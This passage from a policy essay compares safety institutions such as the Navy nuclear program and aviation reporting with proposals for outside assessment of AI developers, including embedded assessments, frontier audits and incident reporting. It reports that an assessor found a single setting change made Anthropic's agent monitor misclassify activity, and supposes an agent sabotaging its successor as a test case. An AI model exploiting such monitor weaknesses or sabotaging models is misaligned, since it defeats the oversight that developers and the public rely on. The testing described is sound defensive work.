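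Ouchi's clans and Wijen's farmers' clubs rely on people who want the right result even when nobody is checking. The US Navy's nuclear program is a well-known example. For about three decades its founder, Admiral Hyman Rickover, personally interviewed officers who applied, and the program trained them intensively. INPO's first president had commanded the first nuclear submarine, and Rees describes how former Navy officers brought the program's values to the civilian nuclear industry.

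The Navy has run its reactors for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. By the rule of three, this good record supports an accident rate below about 1 in 2,300 per reactor-year, but it is too short to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. It also isn't enough to separate the effects of choosing the right people, strict procedures and generous funding.

A group that trusts its own judgment may stop listening to outsiders. Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing seven astronauts, NASA managers had come to treat foam hitting the shuttle as a maintenance problem because earlier flights had survived such strikes. The board that investigated the accident described a culture too sure of itself to take outside criticism seriously.

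Training can also become a ritual. In 2014 the Navy announced that it was expelling at least 34 sailors for cheating on a qualification exam at a nuclear training site. The cheating had gone on for at least seven years.

### What AI companies have tried

Many recent proposals for AI adapt one or more of these remedies.

| Arrangement for AI | Closest older remedy | Carried out so far | Missing or only proposed |
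|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded assessment | Peer inspection, though by outsiders; watching effects | Short projects at Anthropic and OpenAI | Continuous assessment with full access |
| Frontier auditing | Safety case | Limited outside assessments | Audits that could rule out serious deception |
| Review of compliance with safety frameworks | Safety case | Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Routine reviews of every developer |
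| Incident reporting | Aviation reports | Legal duties and some voluntary disclosure | Protection like that for pilots |
| Shared response plans | Peer institute | One joint testing exercise | Agreed plans and a permanent forum |

In an embedded assessment, outsiders get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the first took place in March 2026. One employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. For example, changing a single setting made the system misclassify agents' activity, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. Someone who only read a description of the monitoring would probably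 have missed this.

In July and August, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They couldn't query the model involved, and the incident was so large that they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other developers. Readers therefore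 have to trust METR's judgment, although METR was able to tell them how much it relied on evidence they can't see.

The closest thing to an independent check on a safety framework came from the same visit. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reviewer who treated the review as a formality would have had little reason to raise this. Illinois's SB 315, as Charnock and colleagues describe it, goes further by requiring large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law.

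### How much access is enough?

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving such access to a METR team. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors.

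Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its six-week project, due to begin in early December. Transluce takes no payment and controls its own report, but OpenAI approves its staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask Transluce to redact any non-public information. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will get the full report. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious gap, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

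Critics made the same point in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Apollo's project, with six people for four months, is larger than Transluce's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to let it explain its limitations publicly.

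In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations asked for evaluators to have the same access as a company's most trusted employees, along with protection from lawsuits and secure funding if they reach unflattering conclusions. They would allow companies to redact only for specific reasons, such as security or customers' privacy, and only for a limited time. OpenAI's own principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it needs a deadline, or a company could use it to keep a finding hidden.

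Access alone would not be enough either. The NRC had inspectors based at Davis-Besse, and one of them may have seen photographs of the corrosion without recognizing the danger.

### Audits, incident reports and shared plans

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors check companies' safety claims against confidential evidence. This resembles a safety case with an outside critic, though the auditors would also examine how the whole company manages risk. The proposal has four levels of assurance. Auditors rely more on what the company tells them at the lower levels, and could rule out major deception at the highest. The best current practice reaches only the first level. Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to reach the second soon and say that nobody can yet carry out the top two.

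The paper warns that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". It proposes a body to supervise auditors and rules to stop companies from shopping for lenient ones. It also proposes that reports lapse when the facts behind them change, since an audit of an AI system can go out of date within days. Several contributors work for organizations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in more auditing, but these are sensible precautions against the problems in the Nimrod case.

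Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. For instance, if a developer claims that its monitoring would catch an agent trying to sabotage its successor, an assessor could attempt the sabotage, as METR did with Anthropic's monitoring.

Incident reporting for AI is still far from the aviation model. California's law offers companies and engineers nothing like the waiver pilots get for reporting honest mistakes. Copying that waiver directly might not work, because pilots report their own errors, whereas a company's lawyers would probably decide what it reports. A waiver would be more useful for individual engineers than for companies, provided a neutral body collected the engineers' reports, as NASA does for pilots.

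Peer inspection among AI companies has barely begun. OpenAI (2025) reports that in the summer of 2025 it and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a permanent forum and shared protocols for responding when prevention fails, modeled on nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and critical infrastructure. Companies would tell one another in advance what they would do if they saw particular warning signs, and how they would decide. Nobody has set this up. Mengesha expects companies to invest too little in it because a few would pay for something that benefits everyone.

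Nuclear companies overcame this problem because they shared the losses from an accident. AI companies share some of these losses, and leaders of several rivals endorsed embedded evaluation after the Hugging Face break-in. But AI companies also compete for customers, while nuclear companies in the 1980s were local electricity monopolies and mostly did not. If one AI company's accident sent its customers to the others, the others would have less reason to prevent it.

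### When to expect failure

| Remedy | Expect it to fail when | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Protected reports | Reporting is risky, or nobody with the power to change things reads the reports | The same hazard keeps appearing in the reports |
| Peer inspection | Members gain from one another's accidents, or no regulator stands behind the inspectors | No member ever pays a price for a bad grade |
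| Safety case | The writers have already decided that the system is safe | No draft has ever led to a change in the system |
| Watching effects | The harm is too rare or too slow to provide feedback | Only managers judge whether a policy works |
| People who care about the goal | Staff leave quickly, or are more loyal to the organization than to the people at risk | People who disagree leave or stop speaking up |

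Embedded assessments and audits are likely to fail if the company can control what the public learns. Charnock and colleagues mention that exit clauses could let a developer withdraw before assessors publish their findings. If assessors found serious problems at four of ten companies and three of those four withdrew, the public would see seven reports, six of them reassuring. People might conclude that 86% of companies were in good shape when the true figure was 60%.

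A voluntary system also exposes companies that let assessors in while sparing those that refuse. A legal requirement would remove both problems, but it would also bring in companies that want only the certificate and would look for the least demanding auditor.
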